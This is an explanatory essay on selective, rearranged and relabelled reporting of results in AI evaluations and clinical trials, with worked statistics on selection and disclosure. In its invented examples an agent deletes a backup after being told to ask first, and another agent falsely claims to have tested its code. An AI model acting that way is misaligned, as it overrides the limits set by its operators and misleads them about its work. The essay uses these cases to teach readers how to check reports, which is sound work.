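# Selective and rearranged publication of evaluation results, and how to check reported results against original records

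## How a published report can depart from its original record

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on what the results were. It occurs in drug trials, laboratory science, the publication of state papers and the testing of AI models. Such work leaves an original record, such as patient files, notebooks, telegrams, recordings or computer logs. Somebody later uses that record to produce a published report, which may be a journal article, a volume of documents, a leaderboard entry or a company announcement. The report is nearly always far smaller than the record, and a reader who has only the report can come to believe something false even if every sentence in it is true.

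Leaving out results is the best-known way a published report can depart from its original record. An author can also quote only part of a conversation, change the order of events, give a number a misleading name, or average results that should not be combined.

### Original records in four fields

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) uses the term "source records" for a clinical trial's original documents and data, or certified copies of them, such as medical charts, pharmacy records, readings from wearable devices and answers that participants enter themselves. An audit trail shows who entered or changed each item, when and, where applicable, why. The trial's protocol sets out its objectives, design and statistical plan. Pre-specification means fixing and dating such a plan before anyone sees the results, which lets readers later compare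 the published article with it. Outcome switching means replacing, dropping or adding to the measures that the investigators had said they would report.

Laboratory regulators define raw data in different ways. FDA's *Definitions*, a page of the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the term for worksheets, memoranda and notes that result from original observations and are necessary for the "reconstruction and evaluation of the report". The OECD definition, quoted on the same page, includes all original records of the study, without requiring that they be necessary for the report. A failed experiment left out of the report is not obviously necessary for reconstructing it, though one could argue that it is necessary for evaluating it. The OECD's definition is safer for detecting selective reporting because it clearly includes the records of such experiments.

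Archivists care about where records came from and what order they were kept in. Provenance is the documented path of a record from its making to its current reader. The Society of American Archivists uses the term mainly for the person, family or organisation that created or received the items, and the principle of provenance is to keep records of different origin apart. Dal Libraries' *Original order* adds the sequence the creator gave the records, which file numbers or dates on labels often reveal. French archivists once rearranged papers by subject, which makes a topic easier to find but makes it harder to see which letter answered which.

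An AI evaluation gives a model a series of tasks and scores its output. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line and take a series of steps on their own. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, supplies the tools and collects the answers. Elicitation refers to the prompts, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and changing it can greatly change the model's score. The run log is the original record of all this.

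The public usually gets a system card, a developer's document on how it tested a model. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the older model card, which described a model's uses, limits and test results; developers then widened the format to cover the whole deployed system. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, while Google favours model cards and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful requests and the model's conduct as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes sections on jailbreaks, health questions, hallucinations and deception of users.

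Outsiders can check only some of the claims in a system card. Moshood and colleagues identified 56 safety claims in two system cards and judged that 29 could be tested by prompting the finished model. Most of the others concerned internal matters or evaluation procedures that outsiders could not repeat. Those claims can be checked only against the developer's own records.

### What a run log contains

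Inspect, an evaluation program from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a concrete picture. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the program writes a log for every task it evaluates, with these contents:

- the status of the evaluation (started, success or error), with details of any error
- the task, the model and the time of creation
- the settings under which the model generated its answers
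- every sample, meaning every single problem, with its input, the model's output, the target answer and the score
- the overall results and the number of tokens used (a token is a word or a piece of one)
- later changes to scores, with the old value, the author of the change and the reason

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also treats tool calls, the tools' replies, timestamps and any reasoning the model wrote down as part of the log. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading is often where a clear result goes wrong. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a system that stores two model names for each run, the one the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the same name may not always refer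 to the same model.

A transcript is the part of a run log that shows one run from its first prompt to its last output. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes a log as containing many samples, each with many messages and events.

Reporting a result only as pass or fail leaves out the detail in the original record. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent may pass a bug-fixing task by understanding the bug or by copying the fix from the project's history. A report can also leave out failed attempts. Inspect writes a log even when an evaluation is interrupted, and a retry creates a new file alongside the old one. Establishing the denominator, the number of all runs, cases or attempts from which an author took the reported ones, therefore requires the whole folder rather than just the last file.

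### Eight runs and five true reports

Suppose a company tests Alder, an invented coding agent, on the single task of repairing a broken program on a server. Before the first run, the company writes down its main measure, task completion, which requires the repaired program to pass all ten checks. The company tests two versions, a preview and the release version that customers will get. It gives each run either a large or a small token budget, which caps how much text the agent may process. After run 4, the engineers add an instruction to ask before deleting any file.

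| Run, in order | Version | Token budget | Deletion rule | Checks passed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | preview | large | no | 10 | yes |
| 2 | preview | large | no | 10 | yes |
| 3 | preview | small | no | 7 | no |
| 4 | release | large | no | 10 | yes |
| 5 | release | large | yes | 8 | no |
| 6 | release | small | yes | 6 | no |
| 7 | preview | small | yes | 7 | no |
| 8 | release | small | yes | 6 | no |

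A fair summary would be that Alder completed the task in three of eight runs, that the release version did so in one of four, and that Alder never did so on a small budget or under the deletion rule. It is hard to tell whether the rule did any harm, because three of the four later runs also had the small budget.

In its announcement, the company could describe only runs 1, 2 and 4 and state that Alder completed the task in every run shown. This is omission, which means leaving out items that belong to the record. The statement would be true, but a reader would take Alder for a reliable agent. We can use the theory of selection to calculate how far such a choice can shift a result.

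Excerpting is publishing part of a document or transcript without the context that determines its meaning. Suppose that in run 5, Alder wrote that it would not delete a backup without asking. Printed alone, the line looks like good judgment. The full transcript shows that Alder had just received instructions to ask, and that eleven steps later it deleted the backup anyway. Kirgis and colleagues similarly warn that people who search logs for cheating need the full instructions and constraints an agent worked under to decide whether it cheated.

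Reordering means presenting events, passages or analyses in a sequence other than the one in which they occurred. Two sentences are enough to mislead readers this way: "Our engineers have told Alder to ask before deleting files. Alder completed the repair in three runs." Readers assume the events happened in that order and conclude that Alder still completes the repair when it has been told to ask first. In fact, all three completions came before the instruction, and there were none after it.

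Relabelling keeps a number the same but changes what it appears to describe. A company can relabel the main measure. Alder passed 64 of 80 checks, so the company can announce a score of 80%, even though the measure it fixed in advance gives 37.5%. (This is also outcome switching.) A company can also relabel the model tested. The preview version of Alder completed the task in two of four runs, while the version customers will get completed it in one of four. Because the preview is also called Alder, the company can truthfully report that "Alder completed the task in two of four runs" without saying which version it tested.

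Both versions can easily happen without any intent to deceive. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace a reported score of 0.994 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, to one member of that family, MATH-500. They also found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. Different names can also reflect a real difference. Anthropic released a single model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have different safeguards. The model that outsiders test may also differ from the one released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, thezvi notes that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model, so readers can allow for the difference.

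Merging means combining unlike results into one figure. The company announces that Alder completed the task in three of eight runs. It has omitted no runs and used the measure it promised, but the figure is misleading because Alder completed three of four runs on the large budget and none of four on the small one. The combined rate of 37.5% doesn't describe what a customer would get on either budget. It also depends on how many runs used each budget. With six large-budget runs and two small-budget runs, the same agent would be expected to score about 56%, even though its success rate on each budget was unchanged.

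Token budgets can affect evaluation results, and reports can misstate them. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which cybersecurity agents kept improving as their token use grew by orders of magnitude. One section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave a limit of one million tokens; six days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget. Anyone who compared that result with another model's million-token score before the correction was unknowingly comparing results from different budgets.

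### Fabrication and faulty tests

The same eight runs have now yielded 100%, 80%, 50% and 37.5% without any invented data. Fabrication would be listing a ninth run that never took place, or entering run 8 as a success. Relabelling comes close to fabrication. If the company had written that *the release version* completed two of four runs, the sentence would have been false.

A checker can catch an invented result by looking up each published item in the genuine record, where an invented result has no counterpart. A checker who does this will find no error in the five departures, because every published item does have a counterpart. To detect them, the checker also has to go through the record and see what happened to the results that were not published.

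A report can match its original record and still mislead if the test itself is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service clerk, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks: nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The score estimates the chance that an agent succeeds five times out of five. Across 13 agents, it averaged 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. A developer who published the full-test score would be reporting its log accurately, but the score would understate what the agent can do.

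### Three questions for every case

Some selection is unavoidable. Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes, and a single agent run can go on for thousands of steps, so readers need a shorter report. Developers also have reasons to withhold material. Kirgis and colleagues name trade secrets, privacy and contamination, which is the risk that future models will train on published test material and so score too well. Privacy is an even greater concern with patients' files. The logs themselves are also selective, since by default Inspect keeps the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error.

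So it is no use objecting to selection as such. More useful is to ask, of any report:

1. Did the authors state the rule by which they selected?
2. Did they fix that rule before they saw the results?
3. Do they give the number of items they left out?

The same questions apply to departures other than omission. An excerpt leaves out the rest of the transcript and the other transcripts, and a merged average leaves out the separate results. For a rearranged account, the question is what rule determined the arrangement.

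A "no" does not always mean that a report is misleading. If the company had written "we describe the three completed runs, out of eight, to show how Alder works", it would have chosen the runs after seeing the results but misled nobody. Of the three things, the number left out is the easiest to supply and often the most useful. Whether the authors fixed their rule in time is the hardest to establish from a report alone, because that takes a dated document from before the work. Similarly, Reuel and colleagues left commitments made before a run out of their reporting format because such decisions seldom leave a trace in what developers publish and belong in a preregistration system.

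The repair of τ-Bench shows how the questions apply to careful research. Kirgis and colleagues described their procedure and reported that they dropped 25 of the 50 tasks. But they built their criteria after seeing the scores, starting from tasks on which agents almost never succeeded. Their figures imply that agents averaged only about 1.6% on the dropped tasks. Dropping tasks that nearly every agent fails will raise the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the doubled score doesn't support the exclusion. The support comes from their review of each task, which they did first with AI graders that were not shown the original verdicts and then by hand.

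Developers sometimes disclose some of these details without being asked. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a recheck of one web-search test had flagged 11 unintended solutions. When the model tried again with the leaks removed, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a second setup, Anthropic said it had rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, a selection it could make only after seeing the scores.

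Other statements don't show how many evaluations, if any, were left out. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says the model matches or beats two earlier ones "on all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". This wording isn't evidence that Anthropic ran other cyber tests and dropped them, but it doesn't rule that out.

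## How true results mislead: the theory of selection and order

### The best of ten scores

Alder's company reached 100% by leaving out five of its eight runs. A developer can get a smaller gain in a more respectable way by testing several versions of a system in full and publishing only the best score. The gain depends on how noisy each score is and how many versions the developer tries.

An agent with a true pass rate of 50% would complete half its runs over a very long series, but in a test of 200 runs it will rarely complete exactly 100. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. If the developer tests ten variants of the agent, perhaps with slightly different prompts, and none of the changes affects the true pass rate, the ten measured scores will still vary, and one will be the highest.

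To find how high the top score will be on average, we measure each score in standard errors from the true rate. With 200 runs, these deviations nearly follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw is at most x, then N independent draws are all at most x with probability Φ(x)^N. This gives the distribution of the largest draw, whose mean we can compute numerically.

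| Equal variants tried | Expected best score, in standard errors above the true rate | Expected published pass rate (true rate 50%, 200 runs each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 54.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 55.4% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 58.9% |

A developer who tests private variants on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena and lists only the best can gain several points without improving anything. Most of the gain comes early, since the first ten variants add 5.4 points and the next ninety only 3.5. Longer tests reduce the gain. With 800 runs per variant, the standard error halves and the best of ten averages 52.7%. The gain is also smaller if all the variants are tested on the same tasks and get lucky or unlucky on them together.

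Variants usually do differ a little, so the best score reflects both merit and luck. Suppose the true rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and the best of ten averages 56.3%. True differences account for only about a quarter of the variance in the scores, so about the same share of the winner's excess over 50% is real, and its true rate averages 51.5%. The developer was right to pick this variant, but 56.3% overstates its pass rate, so the developer should run it again and publish the new score.

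Economists know the same effect from auctions, where it is called the "winner's curse". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes companies bidding for the mineral rights to a tract of land, each with its own estimate of the oil. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner's estimate tends to be too high even if the estimates are right on average. Bidders can compensate by bidding less, and a reader can similarly mark down a published score, but only if the reader knows roughly how many variants the developer tried.

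### The lowest of five failure rates

In a safety test, a lower rate of harmful answers is better, so selecting the best result makes the reported rate too low. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of risky requests. A test of 200 requests has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the developer measures the rate five times, under five settings that make no real difference, the lowest result will average 10 − 1.16 × 2.1, or about 7.5%. Reporting only that result understates the true rate by about a quarter.

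The distortion is worse for rare failures, which are often the ones people worry about most. If a model fails in 1% of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of finding no failures (0.99^100). If the developer runs five such tests, the chance that at least one finds no failures is about 90% (1 − 0.63^5), and the developer can then publish only that test and truthfully report "no failures in 100 runs".

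A single planned test with no failures in 100 runs rules out true failure rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If that test was instead picked from five because it had the fewest failures, the same result rules out only rates above about 4.5%.

Weak elicitation also biases results toward "not dangerous", even if the developer runs a single test and publishes it. Suppose a company has decided to treat a model as dangerous if it can complete 30% of a set of cyberattack tasks. The model would complete 40% with good tools and a large token budget, but the testers give it poor tools and a small budget, and it completes 25%. The company accurately reports that the model scored below the threshold. Poor elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is. Unlike noise, this error doesn't shrink with more runs, which would only measure the 25% more precisely.

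For dangerous capabilities, the relevant score is the one from the best setup testers can find, since an attacker would look for that setup too. But the highest of many scores is partly due to chance, so it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Testers can correct for this by running the best setup again and using only the new results.

### Twenty outcomes and one success

A researcher can also keep to one experiment and measure many things in it. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A treatment that does nothing therefore has a 5% chance of a "significant" effect on any one outcome, which is a false positive. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is

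1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%.

If there are no real effects and each outcome is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent outcomes and 87% for 40. Outcomes in real studies are often related, as blood pressure and heart attacks are, which usually makes the chance lower. Readers who know that a study tested 20 outcomes can correct for this by requiring a result that would occur by chance only 0.25% of the time (5% divided by 20), which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. They can't make this correction if they see only the one significant outcome.

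Repeated testing can also mislead regulators. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) considers a regulator who approves AI models using a statistical test with a known false-positive rate (the share of bad models that pass). A provider who knows the rate has an incentive to train and submit many borderline or bad models whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. If 5% of bad models pass and approval is worth $1 million, submitting a bad model pays as long as it costs less than $50,000. Twenty such submissions have a 64% chance of producing at least one approval. The regulator in this example sees all twenty, but if a company runs the same test privately and publishes only a pass, readers don't know how many models it tested.

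### Hypotheses written after the results

The order in which a report presents the work can hide how many outcomes there were. In *HARKing*, Kerr (1998) coined the term "hypothesizing after the results are known" for presenting a hypothesis drawn from the results as if it had come before them. He cited survey data suggesting that at least some forms of the practice were widespread and that many people considered them inappropriate.

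Rubin's *The Costs of HARKing* explains the problem with the example of a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and then shows his friends what a good shot he is. Similarly, a researcher tests 20 outcomes, finds one significant result and writes an introduction that predicts it. Readers think the prediction had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, but the researcher had a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result by luck.

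Rubin doesn't think all such rewriting is equally bad. He separates three practices:

- building a new hypothesis out of the results, which he says is never acceptable
- taking a hypothesis word for word from the published literature after seeing the results, which he says is always acceptable
- suppressing a hypothesis the researchers held beforehand, which he accepts only if they tested it poorly and it has no bearing on the conclusions

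His view of the second practice has some merit, because the new data can't have shaped a hypothesis that was already published. But the data can still affect which published hypothesis the researcher chooses. If the literature contains a prediction for most of the 20 outcomes, the researcher can find a respectable source for whichever one succeeds.

Rubin also goes through twelve costs that Kerr attributed to the practice, and thinks it is too early to blame the practice for science's low replication rates (the rates at which repeat studies find the same result). One of his reasons is that critics overlook peer review and public access to research materials and data. This defence is fair when readers have the data, but much weaker when they have only the article. Registered reports, in which a journal reviews the study plan before the results exist, avoid the problem.

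### Stopping at a good moment

A report can include every run, in the right order, and still benefit from selection if the researchers chose when to stop. Suppose again that an agent completes half its tasks. The developer allows up to 100 runs but stops as soon as successes lead failures by ten. If that happens at run 30, the developer will report that the agent completed 20 of 30 tasks, or 67%.

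The successes will lead by ten at some point in about 32% of such tests. If the developer always ran all 100, the successes would be ahead by ten or more at the end only about 18% of the time. In many tests the successes reach a lead of ten and then lose it, but a developer who stops early doesn't see this.

If a developer stops after 30 runs because the score is good, there are no omitted runs, because the later runs never took place. The run log looks the same as it would if the developer had planned 30 runs. To tell the difference, a reader needs a dated plan or some other record of the decision to stop.

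### Sequences that suggest a false cause

The invented announcement about Alder placed three successes after an instruction, though they had happened before it. But even events reported in their true order can suggest a false cause if the company acted in response to an extreme result.

Suppose a company runs 200 safety tests each month on a model with a constant failure rate of 10%. Over five months, the worst monthly figure will average about 12.5%. The company reacts to that month by adding a safeguard that has no effect. The following month's expected figure is still 10%. The company can now write, "After failures reached 12.5%, we added a safeguard, and the rate fell to 10%." The sentence is true, but most readers will conclude that the safeguard prevented a fifth of the failures.

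Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme measurement usually reflects some luck, which doesn't carry over to the next one. Publishing all the monthly figures would help, because readers could see that they had also risen and fallen before the safeguard. Running the model with and without the safeguard in the same month would be better still.

### What one striking excerpt is worth

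Selection matters most when a report consists of a single example. Suppose somebody publishes a transcript in which an agent claims to have tested its code when it hasn't. Readers want to know whether this agent makes false claims often (in 10% of runs) or rarely (in 1%). Before seeing the transcript, they think there is a 10% chance that it does so often.

Using Bayes' rule, they multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the agent often makes false claims, divided by its probability if the agent rarely does. For a single run chosen in advance, the ratio is 10% / 1% = 10. The odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, so the probability that the agent often makes false claims rises from 10% to 53%.

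Now suppose the publisher searched N transcripts and would have published a false claim from any of them. The evidence is then that at least one of the N transcripts contains a false claim, which has probability 1 − 0.9^N if false claims are common and 1 − 0.99^N if they are rare.

| Transcripts searched | Chance of finding an example if false claims are common | Chance if they are rare | Likelihood ratio | Probability that they are common, after the excerpt |
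|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 53% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 6.8 | 43% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1.0 | 10% |

Readers can learn almost nothing about how often the agent makes false claims from an excerpt the publisher found by searching 500 transcripts, because the publisher would almost certainly have found a false claim whether the agent makes them often or only occasionally.

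Readers usually don't know N. In that case, the answer is much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. If they consider it equally likely that the publisher looked at one transcript or at 100, the likelihood ratio is 1.7 and the probability rises only to 16%. This is because large searches produce striking excerpts much more often than small ones do, so the excerpt is itself evidence of a large search.

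The publisher could help by reporting how many false claims it found and in how many transcripts. Three false claims in 100 transcripts would favour the "rare" hypothesis by about ten to one, even though the published transcript seemed to count against the agent on its own. The same calculation applies to flattering excerpts, such as Alder's line about not deleting a backup.

A single excerpt can still disprove a universal claim. If a company has said its agent *never* makes false claims about testing, one genuine transcript of it doing so proves the company wrong, however many transcripts the critic searched to find it.

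### Why silence ought to be bad news

So far the reader has taken the published result more or less at face value. A cleverer reader will ask why a company has published this result and not others. In 1981, two economists, Grossman and Milgrom, argued that selective reporting should collapse if readers ask this. Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

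Suppose five sellers have products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each seller can prove their product's quality at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. If all five say nothing, buyers will assume the average quality, which is 3. The sellers of the 4 and the 5 would therefore do better to prove their quality, and they do. The average among the silent sellers is now 2, so the seller of the 3 proves its quality too. The average then falls to 1.5, and the seller of the 2 does the same. Buyers can then be sure that a silent seller has the worst product. Economists call this process unravelling.

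Milgrom proves it for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. The salesman's commission rises with the amount the buyer purchases, and the buyer purchases more if they expect higher quality. The proof takes three steps:

1. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will choose another report only if it makes the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would.
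2. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives will be right on average, over all the data the salesman might have had.
3. An estimate that is never below the one the full data supports, and equals it on average, must equal it every time. The salesman's reports therefore conceal nothing that matters.

Milgrom notes that his argument is essentially the same as Grossman's. In it, an extremely sceptical buyer treats whatever the salesman withholds as unfavourable. If the salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

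In a variation, the buyer can take in only k of the N pieces of data. The salesman can report the k most favourable, which is selective reporting, but the buyer isn't fooled because the buyer knows N. Suppose the buyer knows there are ten scores, and the salesman gives the three best. If the lowest of those is 85, the buyer concludes that the other seven are 85 or below.

### When readers do not know what exists

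Milgrom notes that his result rests on the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making N a random number that the buyer can't check, but does not analyze that case.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the closely related puzzle of why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. According to the theory of unravelling, investors should punish this silence until it stops. Dye's answer was that investors don't know whether the manager has any information. Some managers are silent because they have nothing to report, and they can't prove it.

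Suppose 100 developers have models whose true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. 75 of them have run a test that reveals their score, and 25 have not, for reasons unrelated to safety. Outsiders know these proportions but can't tell which developers ran the test. Developers who find a score below 33 will stay silent, and the rest will publish. The silent group then consists of the 25 who never ran the test, whose scores average 50, and 25 who are hiding a bad score, whose scores average about 17. The average over both groups is about 33, so a sensible outsider assumes that score for any silent developer, and a developer with a score of 20 gains about 13 points by staying silent.

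Readers in this example reason correctly and are right on average, but they rate the developers who never ran the test at 33, when those developers' true average is 50. The more certain readers are that a test took place, the harder it is for developers to hide a low score. If 99 of the 100 developers had run it, only those with scores below about 9 would withhold their results.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested disclosure theory with a simple experimental game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on whatever they had learned. The experimenters also recorded both players' beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their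 expectations were accurate.

Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. In Dye's model, by contrast, investors reason correctly but lack a fact. In the example of the five sellers, if buyers treat silence as a sign of quality 2.5, the sellers of the 1 and the 2 both gain by saying nothing, although their products average only 1.5. Readers of evaluation reports seldom get feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer withheld, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

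### Disclosure by AI developers

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies this theory to AI, studying how buyers behave when sellers know more about an AI system than buyers do. It notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and uses food labelling as one comparison. When labels are voluntary, makers of healthier products disclose and makers of worse ones often don't. Compulsory labels make the bad qualities visible and shift demand. AI suppliers can likewise advertise favourable benchmarks and say less about limitations and safety risks. The study therefore includes a condition with partial, noisy disclosure, on the grounds that this is closer to real markets than the theory's full disclosure.

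Companies' incentives to publish also depend on the kind of result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) argues that good capability scores help a company sell its models, whereas reporting risks could expose it to lawsuits. It found that only 4 of 13 companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. For the other nine, an outsider faces Dye's problem of not knowing whether a company tested for risks and kept the results to itself or never tested. In the worked example, the developers who hadn't run the test were no less safe than the others. But a company that releases a model without testing it for risks has made a choice, and readers may reasonably hold that against it too.

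Reuel and colleagues try to reduce the uncertainty by asking developers. Their questions include whether a developer ran an evaluation on earlier versions of the model and didn't report it, and what legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication. A full answer would come close to Milgrom's statement "I have reported everything I know". His result also requires that readers can verify that statement, and they would need access to the developer's records to do so.

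## Clinical trials: files and protocols compared with articles

Milgrom's buyers could work out what a salesman was hiding because they knew how much data he had. Journal readers seldom know how much data a study produced, but in medicine other people often do. An ethics committee receives a trial's protocol before the first patient enrols, a public registry receives a summary, and a regulator receives the results if a company wants to sell the drug. Researchers have compared these files with the journal articles.

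### How the comparison works

A researcher starts with an archive, such as all the protocols one ethics committee approved in two years, and looks for the article that came out of each trial. The researcher then lists the outcomes in both documents and notes which ones are missing from the article, which are new, and which switched between primary and secondary. The primary outcome is the trial's main measure, and investigators generally use it to decide how many patients they need. All other outcomes are secondary.

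Many later studies have started with published articles and looked up the plan for each one, which is easier but misses unpublished trials.

The choice of record also matters because a protocol is detailed but contains no results, while a registry entry is public and dated but short and often vague. A regulator's file contains both the plan and the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in support of a marketing application. They must later report the results by the methods they specified in advance and hand over raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis.

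### The Copenhagen protocols

For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues had unrestricted access to the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, where they found 274 protocols for randomised trials from 1994 and 1995. They found no article for 172 of these, because the investigators never began the trial, never finished it or never published it. The other 102 trials had 3,736 outcomes in total.

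In the median trial, the articles gave too little data on half of the efficacy outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes to include them in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant efficacy outcomes as for nonsignificant ones. For example, a trial would have this ratio if its articles fully reported 71% of the significant outcomes and 50% of the others. For harm outcomes the ratio was 4.7, but this estimate came from only 18 trials and had a confidence interval of 1.8 to 12.

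Investigators name primary outcomes in advance to prevent this kind of selection, but in 51 of the 82 trials that defined one, the primary outcomes in the articles differed from those in the protocol. Investigators demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials, dropped one in 20, and introduced one that wasn't in the protocol in 11 (some made more than one of these changes). They didn't acknowledge a change in any of the articles.

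Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether they had any unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but their own protocols and articles showed that all 42 had some. Asking developers about unreported AI evaluations, as Reuel and colleagues propose, may therefore be unreliable.

### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

Comparing a protocol with an article shows which outcomes the article left out, but not how they turned out. Turner and colleagues could see both because they started from the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching articles.

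| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. Most of the gap comes from 22 unpublished trials that were negative or questionable. The rest comes from 11 published trials whose authors highlighted another result as if it were the primary outcome. For nine of these, the article omitted the true primary result.

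Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the selection exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They measured benefit as an effect size, the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The effect size was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher.

We can use their other figures to split this increase roughly in two. If we keep the FDA's numbers but drop the unpublished trials, the effect size rises from 0.31 to 0.37. Using the journals' numbers for the published trials raises it to 0.41. So leaving out whole trials inflated the effect size somewhat more than rewriting the results of published ones. The drugs still beat placebo in the complete data, but by less than in the journal articles.

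Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in a follow-up article with the same main title. They examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, companies published seven (47%) faithfully, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The journal articles exaggerated the effect size by 0.05 (0.29 against 0.24), half as much as for the older drugs.

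Six of the remaining eight trials never appeared in a journal. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, are an example of merging. Neither had a significant primary result. A journal article combined them in a single pooled analysis that handled dropouts differently, and the pooled result was significant. When the 2022 team pooled the FDA's results for the same two trials using the original method, the result was not significant (P = 0.27), so merging alone would not have produced a significant result.

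The improvement coincided with stricter rules. In 2004 the main association of medical journal editors announced that it would require registration before a trial began, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these policies played a major role, but concede that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of the change anyway. The exaggeration in the newer trials also depends on which doses they count, and falls to zero if they include only those the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA picks doses partly by how well they did in trials, so this restriction removes many of the failures from the comparison.

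### How common is outcome switching?

Jones and colleagues (2015) reviewed 27 studies and found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy between the planned and published primary outcome. Recent articles still often cite this figure. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, compare it with a 2023 meta-analysis of 89 articles, whose estimate was also about a third (confidence interval 29% to 37%).

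Individual studies vary a lot. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, examined cancer drug trials whose primary outcome was an indirect measure such as tumour response. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, sampled trials of that disease. Hannink's 2013 comparison of surgical trials appears in *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*. Prieto and colleagues give the figures for a 2009 study by Mathieu and colleagues.

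| Study | Trials in which the primary outcome differed | Differences that favoured a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2004 | 51 of 82 (62%) | 16 of the 41 trials that could be judged |
| Mathieu and colleagues, 2009 | 46 of 147 (31%) | 19 of the 23 that could be judged |
| Hannink, 2013 | 75 of 152 (49%) | 21 of 75 |
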